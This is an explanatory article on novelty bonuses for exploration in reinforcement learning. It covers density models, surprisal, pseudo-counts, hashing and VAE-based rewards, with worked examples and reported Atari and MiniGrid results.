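# Density models as novelty signals in reinforcement learning, and the noisy-TV problem

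## What is a novelty bonus, and where does a density model come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A novelty bonus is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it reaches a situation unlike those it has met before. The bonus encourages exploration, because some tasks give reward so rarely that an agent with no other incentive never finds it. New situations are easy to recognize in a small maze but hard to recognize when the agent sees the world as images. One answer is a density model, a statistical model that the agent trains on its past observations and that assigns a probability to any observation. The agent then treats improbable observations as new. Randomness complicates this, because an unpredictable input can stay improbable no matter how long the agent looks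 at it.

### Agents, policies and sparse reward

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a video frame, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The state is the full situation of the environment, and an observation may show only part of it, just as a camera in one room of a house doesn't show the other rooms. Researchers often assume that the observation shows everything that matters, as Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, and then write s for both the state and the observation.

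A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of choosing each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts the value of a reward to about a third.

Suppose a maze has ten rooms in a row. Each room has four doors. One leads onward, and the other three lead back to the first room. The right door in the tenth room gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. An agent that picks doors at random gets through on each attempt with probability (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. It learns nothing from failed attempts, since every door it has tried gave the same reward of 0.

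The usual exploration rule, ε-greedy, is no help here. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, except with a small probability ε, when it picks an action at random. But before the first success, all the estimates are equal. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019), such rules work when nearly every action earns some feedback, but almost never when reward follows only a long and specific sequence of actions. The survey's example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to cross rooms full of traps and scores only for finding objects or reaching an exit. The first level has 24 rooms. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reported that most published agents explored few of them and averaged a score close to zero.

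A designer could instead add hints to the reward by hand, which is called reward shaping. This requires knowledge of the task, and it can backfire. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a small extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

### The reward formula and the visit count

A novelty bonus requires no such knowledge. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the total reward at each step as

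r = r_ext + β·r_int

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward, which the environment gives for the task, r_int is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, and β is a positive weight that the designer picks. The agent learns from the sum with whatever algorithm it would have used anyway. Some researchers put a weight on both terms and set the extrinsic one to zero, so that the agent trains on its bonus alone. The two rewards also differ in kind, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. The extrinsic reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment. The intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own history, so the same room can pay well early in training and almost nothing later.

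In a maze with few states, the agent can count its visits to each one. If N(s) is the number of times it has visited state s, the standard choice is r_int = 1/√N(s), which makes the bonus β/√N(s). The agent receives β on its first visit to a room, half of that on the fourth and a tenth on the hundredth. In the ten-room maze, it receives the full β when it first happens to enter the second room, so it learns which door leads there. From the second room, it has a one-in-four chance of finding the third. The agent now has to search among four doors ten times in succession, instead of searching once among a million routes.

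The bonus uses a square root because it is meant to track how wrong the agent may still be. When an agent estimates the average outcome of an action from N tries, its error shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Bellemare and colleagues describe an algorithm by Strehl and Littman (2008) that counts each state-action pair and adds a bonus of this form. For small problems, there is a proven limit on how far that agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus of 1/N also appears in the literature, but it shrinks too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues cite a result by Kolter and Ng (2009) that no algorithm whose bonus stays below a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

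Counting states fails when the states are images. Even a black-and-white picture of 42 by 42 pixels can take 2¹⁷⁶⁴ different values, a number with 532 digits, and a moving cloud or a ticking clock is enough to make each frame unique. N(s) is then zero for almost every frame the agent sees. A kitchen in which one chair has moved gets the same full bonus as a room the agent has never entered, so the bonus can't guide exploration. One remedy is to make the counts coarser. *#Exploration* (2016) turns each state into a short hash code and counts the codes, so that similar states can share a count. This worked surprisingly well on many tasks, but its success depends on how coarse the code is and whether it keeps the information the task needs.

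### Density models and surprisal

A density model uses a probability instead of a count. The simplest one divides each count by the total. Suppose the agent has stored 1,000 frames of a house, 800 of the corridor, 199 of the kitchen and one of the cellar. The model gives the corridor a probability of 0.8, the kitchen 0.199 and the cellar 0.001.

The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, −log p(s). With natural logarithms the corridor has a surprisal of 0.22, the kitchen 1.61 and the cellar 6.91. An agent that takes surprisal as its intrinsic reward therefore earns about thirty times as much in the cellar as in the corridor. (When observations are continuous, the model gives a density, which can exceed 1. Surprisal can then be negative, and only differences between observations mean anything.)

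Surprisal and the count bonus rank these three rooms in the same order, but they behave differently over time. If the agent collects a million frames, 1,000 of them from the cellar, the cellar's share is still one in a thousand and its surprisal is still 6.91. The count bonus, ignoring β, has dropped from 1 to 0.03. Surprisal measures rarity, and something rare can still be familiar. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, object for this reason to machine learning's habit of calling every low-probability event novel. They argue that an event that happened once and left a vivid memory is familiar when it happens again, however improbable it was.

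A model that simply uses each frame's share of past observations as its probability has the same flaw as the tally, since it gives every unseen frame a probability of zero. A useful density model generalises, so after training on many views of the kitchen, it assigns a moderate probability to the kitchen with the chair moved and a far lower one to an unknown room. Bellemare and colleagues used this property to derive a pseudo-count, an estimated number of visits, from how the model's probability for a frame changes with training.

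### Novelty and surprise

A density model in this sense gives p(s), the probability of a frame regardless of what came just before. Its surprisal, −log p(s), measures novelty, which is how unlike past observations the frame is. A forward model gives p(s′|s,a), the probability that s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. Its surprisal, −log p(s′|s,a), measures surprise, which is how far the next frame departs from what the model predicted from s and a.

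A familiar picture that appears at an unexpected time is surprising but not novel. Say the agent has spent 30% of its life in the kitchen. It opens a door that has led to the bedroom 999 times out of 1,000 and finds the kitchen. The frame's surprisal is 1.2 under the density model, which is unremarkable, and 6.9 under the forward model. Barto and colleagues give everyday examples, such as a driver who has just pressed the unlock button and finds the car door locked, though a locked car door is nothing new. In some brain experiments, volunteers hear a cow's "moo" in the middle of a series of plain tones. Neuroscientists classify the response as "novelty", although every volunteer has surely heard a cow before.

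Conversely, an observation can probably be new without being very surprising. When an on-screen step counter turns from 4,999 to 5,000, the agent receives an image it has never seen, but a forward model that has learned how the counter works predicts it almost perfectly. Barto and colleagues suspect that surprise may always accompany novelty, since something never met before must violate the agent's expectations, but this seems too strong for a forward model that generalises.

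*Novelty is not surprise* reports decision-making experiments in which people used surprise to adjust how fast they learned in a changing environment, and novelty as a motive to explore. Designers of artificial agents also use both signals. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sorts most of the popular intrinsic rewards into two families, rewards for novel states and rewards for prediction errors. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) treats novelty and surprise as complementary signals for agents that learn from images.

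### How a variational autoencoder assigns a probability

For images the agent needs a density model that copes with thousands of pixels at once. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, is one candidate. Its training objective relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

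KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

KL(p‖q) is the average extra surprisal from using q to predict events that follow p. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The order of p and q matters. For example, if p is a fair coin and q gives heads a probability of 0.9, KL(p‖q) is 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37.

A VAE consists of two neural networks with a narrow channel between them. It processes an observation x as follows:

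1. The encoder turns x into a distribution over codes, q(z|x). A code z is a short list of numbers, and for each of them the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. The VAE draws one code from that distribution by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With the randomness confined to ε, training can adjust μ and σ by ordinary gradient methods.
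3. The decoder turns z back into a distribution over observations, p(x|z). For real-valued pixels this is typically a normal distribution around a reconstructed image.

There is also a prior, p(z), a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on any observation. Kingma and Welling use a standard normal. Prior and decoder together define a density model: draw a code from the prior, decode it, and the result is a random image. The probability of a given image x is the average of p(x|z) over all the codes that the prior could produce. That average is out of reach for a neural network decoder, because there are far too many codes to try. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

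log p(x) ≥ ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction term, where E is the average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. This term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from its code. If the decoder uses a normal distribution over pixels, the term equals the negative squared error between the image and its reconstruction, divided by twice the variance, plus a constant.

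The second is the KL term, which penalizes the encoder for producing codes that stray from the prior. For a single code number, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when the encoder returns exactly the prior (μ = 0, σ = 1). It rises to 2 for a mean of 2, and to 3.8 if the encoder also narrows σ to 0.1. The encoder therefore produces precise, unusual codes only when they improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the encoder from collapsing to a single exact code per image, which would leave an ordinary autoencoder, and keeps the codes spread over the region that the prior covers.

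The gap between log p(x) and the ELBO is a KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the ideal one, p(z|x), which nobody can compute. So an agent can calculate the negative ELBO for every frame, but the result equals the surprisal plus an unknown, non-negative error.

### What more data can and cannot remove

An outcome can have high surprisal because the model is still poor or because the outcome is random. Suppose again that the coin is fair, but the model gives heads a probability of 0.9. The model's average surprisal per toss is then 1.20. Of this, 0.51 is the KL divergence from the true coin to the model, which shrinks towards zero as the model is trained on more tosses. The other 0.69 is the entropy of the coin, the average surprisal that remains even for a perfect model. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness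 in the environment, which more data can't remove. Murphy splits the average surprisal of any forward model in the same way, into an entropy and a KL divergence. Only the epistemic part reflects what the agent can still learn, but a bonus based on surprisal rewards both parts.

If a television in one room of the maze shows static, it produces a picture at every step that the agent has never seen and could not have predicted. An agent that seeks novelty or surprise can keep collecting its bonus in front of the screen and never reach the exit. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) discusses this failure under its usual name, the noisy-TV problem.

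## How can a density model stand in for counting visits?

A count bonus depends on the visit count N(s), which is zero for nearly every image, and surprisal stays high for things that are rare but familiar. Bellemare and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring how much a density model's probability for a frame rises when the model trains on that frame once more. This training changes the model a good deal the first time the agent sees a room, but very little by the thousandth time, however rare the room is. They calculated the pseudo-count, an estimate of the number of visits, from the size of the change.

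### Two equations and their solution

Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a frame before training on it, and ρ′ the probability that it gives the same frame immediately afterwards. Now suppose the model were a simple tally, with N̂ sightings of this frame among n̂ frames in all. One more sighting would raise both numbers by one:

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, so there are two equations and two unknowns. From the equation for ρ, n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the equation for ρ′ gives ρ′(N̂/ρ + 1) = N̂ + 1, and therefore

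N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a state has been visited 4 times in 100 steps. Its observed frequency is ρ = 4/100 = 0.04, and after one more visit it is ρ′ = 5/101, or about 0.0495. With these values, the formula returns exactly 4, the true count.

A cellar seen once in 1,000 frames has the same surprisal as one seen 1,000 times in a million, because ρ is 0.001 in both cases. One more view nearly doubles the probability in the short history, to ρ′ = 0.001998, but barely raises it in the long one, to ρ′ = 0.001001. The resulting pseudo-counts are 1 and 1,000.

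If the density model is a simple tally, the pseudo-count equals the real count, and an unseen frame still gets zero. The method becomes useful when the model generalises. Suppose the agent sees two frames for the first time, one of a familiar kitchen with a chair moved and one of a room it has never entered. Training on each frame raises its probability by 0.0001, from 0.001 to 0.0011 for the kitchen and from 0.00001 to 0.00011 for the room. The kitchen frame then has a pseudo-count of about 10 and the room frame about 0.1, whereas a tally would give both zero.

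The probability of a whole image is usually so small that programs store only its logarithm. Bellemare and colleagues therefore also define the prediction gain, the rise in log-probability:

PG = log ρ′ − log ρ

and use it to approximate the pseudo-count:

N̂ ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1)

For the state seen 4 times in 100 steps, the prediction gain is 0.213 and the approximation gives a count of 4.2 instead of 4. The approximation is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ′), which is very close to 1 when ρ′ is as small as it is for images.

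### Conditions on the model

The pseudo-count behaves like a count only if the density model updates roughly as a tally does. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists three conditions for this.

The model must be learning-positive, meaning that training on a frame never lowers the probability the model assigns to it. If that probability fell, the pseudo-count would be negative and meaningless. The model must also train online, exactly once on each frame, in the order the agent encounters them. Training ten times on one stored frame would count as ten visits.

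The remaining condition is that the model's learning rate fall as 1/n, where n is the number of frames so far. A running average shows why. At each step, it multiplies every state's probability by 1 − α, then adds α to the probability of the state just visited. If α = 1/n, the result is the same as the tally. If α stays at 0.01, the pseudo-count formula reduces to N̂ = 99ρ, so a state that takes up 4% of the agent's time has a pseudo-count of about 4, whether after a thousand steps or a million. Bellemare and colleagues discuss the intermediate case in which α falls as n^(−2/3). The model's probabilities then converge to the right values, but the pseudo-counts fall further and further below the real counts. By my arithmetic on their example, 40,000 real visits in a million steps would give a pseudo-count of about 400.

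Their general result requires two ratios to converge as training goes on. The first, r, is the model's probability for a state divided by the state's true frequency. The second, ṙ, is the rise in the model's probability after one sighting divided by the rise a tally would give, and its limit must be above zero. In the n^(−2/3) example, ṙ grows without limit, so the result does not apply. When it does apply, the ratio of a rare state's pseudo-count to its real count approaches r/ṙ. If the model's probability is right but rises ten times as much as a tally's would after each sighting, the pseudo-counts approach a tenth of the real counts.

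A conference reviewer of the paper by Bellemare and colleagues suspected that a state's pseudo-count could fall while the model trains on other states, which a real count never does. The pseudo-count does fall in the running average with α = 0.01, because each step the agent spends elsewhere lowers ρ by 1%, and this lowers the pseudo-count.

### A test with known counts

Bellemare and colleagues used a simple image model called context tree switching (CTS). It works on frames of 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. Each position in the frame has its own predictor, which estimates the probability of the pixel's shade from up to four neighbours above and to the left. The model multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole frame. It is crude, but it learns very fast because it is built on counts.

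They first tried it on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, then repeated both phases. The researchers compared the pseudo-counts for two events, standing at the start and reaching the top of the screen. Cars were in different places at each crossing, so looking for exact matches between frames would have been of little use.

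The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the start position. It also rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken never crossed, because frames of the two events are similar. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio was also wrong. These errors matter less for exploration than the ordering and the growth, since the designer can adjust the weight β to compensate for a constant factor.

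### How fast should the bonus shrink?

Prediction gain could serve as a bonus by itself, and so could information gain, which many researchers had already used as a measure of curiosity. To define information gain, Bellemare and colleagues take a mixture model, which holds many hypotheses and gives each a weight. After every observation, the weights shift towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. The information gain is the KL divergence between the old weights and the new ones. For a mixture of learning-positive models, they prove that

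information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂, and prediction gain ≤ 1/√N̂

Prediction gain (PG) is at least as large as information gain because it equals information gain plus two terms that are never negative. It is also no larger than 1/N̂, because 1/N̂ equals (e^PG − 1)/(1 − ρ′), which is at least e^PG − 1 and therefore at least PG.

In the earlier example, a state was seen 4 times in 100 steps. If the hypotheses are all the fixed probabilities the state might have, weighted to fit that record, the information gain is 0.11, the prediction gain is 0.21, 1/N̂ is 0.25 and 1/√N̂ is 0.5. After 400 sightings in 10,000 steps, the information gain is 0.0012, the prediction gain is 0.0024, 1/N̂ is 0.0025 and 1/√N̂ is 0.05. Prediction gain therefore shrinks about as fast as 1/N̂, while 1/√N̂, the bonus used in classical counting, is by then about twenty times as large as the prediction gain.

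*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) proves a theorem that determines whether the faster decline is a fault. It considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Machine A pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. Machine B always pays slightly less than 3/4, and the agent knows this. The agent picks the machine with the higher estimated payoff, where the estimate for A is its average payoff so far plus a bonus.

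After n tries, the average for A typically misses the true value by about 0.43/√n, which is 0.043 after 100 tries and 0.0043 after 10,000. A bonus of 1/√n is 0.1 and 0.01 at those counts, and it is always more than twice the typical error. A bonus of 1/n is 0.01 and 0.0001, far too little to make up for an unlucky run. Once bad luck pushes the estimate for A below B's payoff, the agent switches to B, gathers no more data about A, and never corrects the mistake. Kolter and Ng prove that for any bonus that stays below β/n^p, with p greater than 1/2, there is a problem on which the agent makes this mistake with probability above 0.15.

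Bellemare and colleagues conclude that bonuses proportional to prediction gain or information gain lead to too little exploration. This is sound as a claim about guarantees, at least where the agent can count states exactly, but weaker as practical advice. Kolter and Ng proposed a 1/n-type bonus and proved that it soon comes close to the best behaviour for an agent with given prior beliefs. In their small test on a five-state chain, it collected more reward than the 1/√n bonus. They also describe the setting of their negative theorem as fairly extreme, with only a small loss even in the worst case.

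Bellemare and colleagues compared the bonuses on 60 Atari games. Prediction gain did well early on, but after 200 million frames 1/√N̂ was ahead of it, and 1/N̂ did poorly. A reviewer had asked whether some other transformation of prediction gain might do just as well. The pseudo-count bonus is itself such a transformation. By the approximation above, 1/√N̂ is √(e^PG − 1), which is nearly √PG for small gains, so the experiment in effect compared prediction gain with its own square root.

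The same reviewer objected to the term "information gain". In earlier work it meant information about how the environment behaves, whereas this density model only learns how often the agent visits each state. When the agent changes its behavior, those frequencies change, so it gains "information" without learning anything about the environment. The objection seems right, and it limits what the theorem implies about curiosity in the older sense, but it does not affect the use of pseudo-counts as counts.

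### Montezuma's Revenge

For their main experiments, Bellemare and colleagues paid the agent a bonus of

β/√(N̂ + 0.01), with β = 0.05

The small constant limits the bonus for a completely new frame to 0.5. The agent was a version of DQN, a neural network that estimates the return of each possible action. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and walk back to a door to leave the first room.

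After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than any published result at the time. By then, one run consistently scored 6,600.

But the learning algorithm made a large difference. With a pseudo-count bonus, A3C, an agent that learns only from its latest experience, averaged 142.5 on this game after 200 million frames in the researchers' standard comparison. That was better than the 0.06 it averaged without the bonus, but far below the DQN result. Across all 60 games, A3C failed to learn on 10 with the bonus and 15 without it.

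### A better image model

Because the bonus depends on the density model, a more accurate model might help the agent explore better. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left. Unlike CTS, it applies the same learned filters everywhere in the image. They had to shrink the network considerably because the agent must evaluate it twice and train it once at every step.

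PixelCNN can meet the condition of online training, and the researchers found that it learned about as well from frames in their natural order as from shuffled ones. It breaks the other two conditions. An update can overshoot and lower the probability of the very frame it is meant to learn, so the model is not reliably learning-positive. And it trained best and most robustly with a constant learning rate of 0.001, not one that falls as 1/n. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore corrected the prediction gain instead of the model:

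N̂ = 1/(exp(c·n^(−1/2)·max(PG, 0)) − 1), with c = 0.1

Negative gains count as zero. The factor n^(−1/2) provides some of the decline that the learning rate fails to produce. The researchers chose this factor because it gave the best exploration in trials, rather than on theoretical grounds.

With this bonus, DQN reached a higher maximum score than with the CTS bonus in 52 of 57 games. The results are more mixed in the seven games that combine hard exploration with sparse reward. The scores below for the two agents with a bonus are maxima over 150 million frames, averaged over three runs. The scores without a bonus are the ones Mnih and colleagues published for DQN in 2015.

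| Game | DQN, no bonus | DQN with CTS | DQN with PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

PixelCNN did much better than CTS on Private Eye and Venture, but CTS, the cruder model, did better on Montezuma's Revenge. Each bonus had only three runs, so some of these gaps may be luck. Still, a better image model does not guarantee better exploration in any particular game. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute PixelCNN's general advantage to its bonus, which varies less from frame to frame and has clearer peaks at rare events. They also built a CTS variant that shares its parameters across the image, as PixelCNN does. This variant did about as well as PixelCNN in the dense-reward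 games they examined but worse in the sparse-reward ones, so shared parameters can't be the whole explanation.

#### Why the bonus never fully fades

Because its learning rate is constant, PixelCNN keeps adjusting to whatever the agent has seen recently, like the running average with α = 0.01, so a familiar frame still produces some prediction gain. If that gain holds steady, the factor n^(−1/2) makes the bonus shrink only as n^(−1/4), and training has to run 16 times as long to halve it. A true count bonus halves when the number of visits quadruples.

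This helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent kept receiving a small reward for large changes of scene, such as entering another room. Ostrovski and colleagues describe these rewards as milestones to which the agent learned to return. It also regularly visited one side of a room where there was nothing to collect. When they increased the bonus by raising c by a factor of 10 or 100, some runs reached record scores, including 6,600 on Montezuma's Revenge, but learning could become less stable. Because they capped the total reward at 1, a greatly inflated bonus makes the reward nearly the same everywhere and no longer guides the agent.

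#### The part played by the learning rule

Both DQN agents relied on what Ostrovski and colleagues call the mixed Monte Carlo update. Ordinary DQN updates its estimate of an action's value using the immediate reward and its estimate for the next state. A bonus at the end of a long route therefore takes many updates to affect the estimated value of the first step, and the bonus may have shrunk by then. The mixed update also uses the return the agent collected over the rest of the episode, so the bonus affects the estimates for every step on the route at once.

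Ostrovski and colleagues trained DQN with the bonus, with the mixed update, with both, and with neither. On the hardest games with sparse reward, neither addition helped much alone, but the two together produced rapid progress. The mixed update alone accounted for most or all of the improvement on Bank Heist and Time Pilot, but it made the agent worse on Breakout. The headline scores on Montezuma's Revenge are therefore evidence for combining the bonus with the mixed update, not for pseudo-counts alone.

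### Where pseudo-counts go wrong

Generalisation makes pseudo-counts useful, but it can also inflate them. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) analysed a model that sorts states into groups and gives every state in a group the same probability. Suppose a group of ten states has received 50 of the agent's 100 visits. Each state in it has ρ = 0.05, and one more visit to the group raises this to ρ′ = 51/1,010, or about 0.0505. The formula then gives every state in the group, even one the agent has never visited, a pseudo-count of about 96, nearly twice the number of visits to the whole group.

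The error arises because each sighting adds one to a single state's count in the original pair of equations, but to all ten states' counts in this model. Ali Taïga and colleagues correct for this by letting the total rise by the size of the group, which requires a second model update per step. Without the correction, the inflated counts make the bonus too small. The researchers show that this can make exploration fail altogether, whereas a bonus that is too large mostly wastes time.

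One experiment used a grid of nine rooms and pseudo-counts that treated each room as one group. The agent earned more reward than one with exact counts during the first 10,000 steps, since it did not have to visit every square. But it had no incentive to move around within a room, and without enough random actions it could fail completely. The correction made no noticeable difference in this test, because the problem was the grouping itself. The pseudo-count for static also depends on grouping, since the model may treat the frames as one group or as endless new ones.

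*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) compared PixelCNN's bonus with the true counts. The agent saw images of a 42-by-42 grid, while the researchers recorded its position. After 100,000 steps, the PixelCNN bonus was on the wrong scale. It was also the same for squares the agent had visited once and squares it had visited 25 times, when it should have been five times larger for the squares visited once. This second failure is more serious than the one in Freeway, because no choice of β can make equal bonuses differ.

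### Counting without an explicit density model

Counting hash codes instead of states also avoids the density model. *#Exploration* computes the codes with SimHash, which multiplies the observation by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. A matrix with k rows gives a k-bit code, and a larger k separates observations more finely.

Raw pixels are a poor basis for judging similarity, so the researchers also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame and then reconstructs it, and they hashed the compressed codes. During training, they added noise to the codes because the network could otherwise encode detail in small differences that are lost when the codes are rounded to bits.

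On Montezuma's Revenge, hashing scored 0 with raw pixels, 75 with the autoencoder and 238 with hand-designed image features, while pseudo-counts scored 3,439. On Frostbite, hashing with the autoencoder scored 5,214 and pseudo-counts scored 1,450. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus, because the hashing agent used a learning algorithm that, like A3C, discards old experience. The researchers give this as one reason for its weaker results.

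Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017), in *EX2*, replace the density model with a classifier. For each state that they want to score, the exemplar, they train the classifier to tell it apart from past states. Half of the training examples are copies of the exemplar and half come from the agent's history. If the exemplar is new, the task is easy. If it makes up a fraction P of the history, some of the past states are identical to it, and the best possible classifier recognises it with a confidence of only

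D = 1/(1 + P), so that P = (1 − D)/D

For a state that makes up 4% of the history, D is 0.96, and the second formula recovers 0.04. The agent obtains a density without modeling images. In practice, one network handles all the exemplars by taking the exemplar as an additional input.

A powerful classifier can tell almost any two images apart, which would make every frame look new. Fu and colleagues therefore add noise to the compressed code the classifier relies on, with a KL penalty like the one in a VAE. The amount of noise controls how similar two states must be to be treated as the same. In their experiments, they used surprisal, −log P, as the bonus instead of a count, although they note that a count bonus is possible for discrete states. EX2 roughly matched hashing on two Atari games and scored 900 against 445 on a third, Venture. The difference was larger in a maze from the first-person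 game Doom, where the agent had to pass through eight rooms to reach the goal. EX2 averaged 0.79 there, hashing 0.33 and the agent without a bonus 0.25.

Lobel and colleagues' Coin Flip Network estimates counts directly. Each time the agent sees a state, the program flips a set of coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the results from the image. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction is their average for that state. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, and the square root of that, 1/√n, is the count bonus. The network needs no probabilities and can train repeatedly on stored frames.

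In the grid test, the Coin Flip Network's bonus followed the true counts closely. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored about the same as PixelCNN, so more accurate counting did not produce a better score there. The method has since spread beyond games. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses it to encourage a language model to try unfamiliar responses, and describes pseudo-counts from density models as impractical for that purpose, partly because of the learning-positive condition.

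## How is a variational autoencoder turned into a reward?

A VAE is poorly suited to pseudo-counts. A pseudo-count depends on a small change in a frame's log-probability, but a VAE provides only the ELBO, which lies below the log-probability by an unknown amount. If the ELBO for a frame rises after training, either the frame has become more probable or the gap has narrowed. Designers therefore usually take the reward straight from the loss that the VAE minimises, which is the negative ELBO:

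loss(s) = −E[log p(s|z)] + KL(q(z|s)‖p(z))

Some methods use the VAE's whole loss as the reward, some use only the reconstruction error, and some use only the KL term. One can also train a VAE to predict the next frame and use its loss as a measure of surprise. These rewards behave very differently as a state becomes familiar.

### The whole loss

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, reward the agent with the whole loss. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, in which the agent sees a square of seven by seven tiles, mostly in front of it. The agent learns with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the return. The training loop is short:

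1. At every step, the VAE encodes and decodes the current view. The agent multiplies the VAE's loss by β and adds it to the extrinsic reward.
2. After 128 steps, A2C updates its two networks on the rewards collected.
3. The VAE trains on the same 128 views, and the agent then discards them.

The reward falls because the VAE is trained on the states the agent visits. Suppose the decoder hasn't been trained on any locked doors and gives one a probability of 0.01. The door then adds 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.1. The loss doesn't fall to zero, though, because it also includes the information needed to specify which of many possible views the VAE received. The loss approximates surprisal, so it stays high for states that are rare but familiar.

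The researchers ran each agent ten times on three tasks. In MultiRoom, the agent walks through three rooms with closed doors between them. In DoorKey, it has to find a key and unlock a door. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key behind one door, use it to open another, and pick up the ball behind that second door. The table gives the average number of frames the agent took to solve each task, counting a run that never solved it as ten million. The last column is for a rival bonus based on empowerment, an agent's control over what it observes next.

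| Task | A2C, no bonus | VAE loss | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| DoorKey | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| KeyCorridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The VAE bonus made learning about twenty times faster in MultiRoom and made no significant difference in KeyCorridor. In DoorKey, its advantage over plain A2C became statistically significant only after Massari and colleagues removed the third run of each agent, in which two of the three agents had failed. This is weak evidence because they decided to remove those runs after seeing the results.

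They also tried the KL term alone and got better results with the whole loss, but they give no figures for this comparison.

### Reconstruction error

An agent can also leave out the KL term and reward itself for frames that its network reconstructs badly. This doesn't even require a VAE. Valencia, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli*, use a plain autoencoder, which assigns no probabilities, and define the novelty of a camera image as

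r = 1 − SSIM(image, reconstruction)

The structural similarity index (SSIM) equals 1 when two images are identical, so a perfect reconstruction earns no reward. The researchers argue that the network's layers hold an implicit memory of everything the agent has seen, so a bad reconstruction indicates something new. They add a separate bonus for surprise, measured as the error of a group of forward models that predict the next image's code.

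Reconstruction error can be high for reasons other than novelty, however. A network that blurs fine detail has a large error on any detailed image, including images from a room it knows well. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Adventurer*, tried to solve this with a bidirectional generative adversarial network, or BiGAN. Its generator turns codes into images and its encoder turns images into codes. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images paired with their codes from generated ones, while the other two learn to fool it. The novelty score is

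B(s) = α·L_G(s) + (1 − α)·L_D(s), with α = 0.9

where L_G is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the frame and its reconstruction, and L_D is the difference between the discriminator's internal features for the two. A slightly shifted object can produce a large pixel error but only a small feature error, so L_D lowers the score of frames that closely resemble familiar ones. After each round of episodes, the BiGAN trains on the states the agent visited, and their scores fall.

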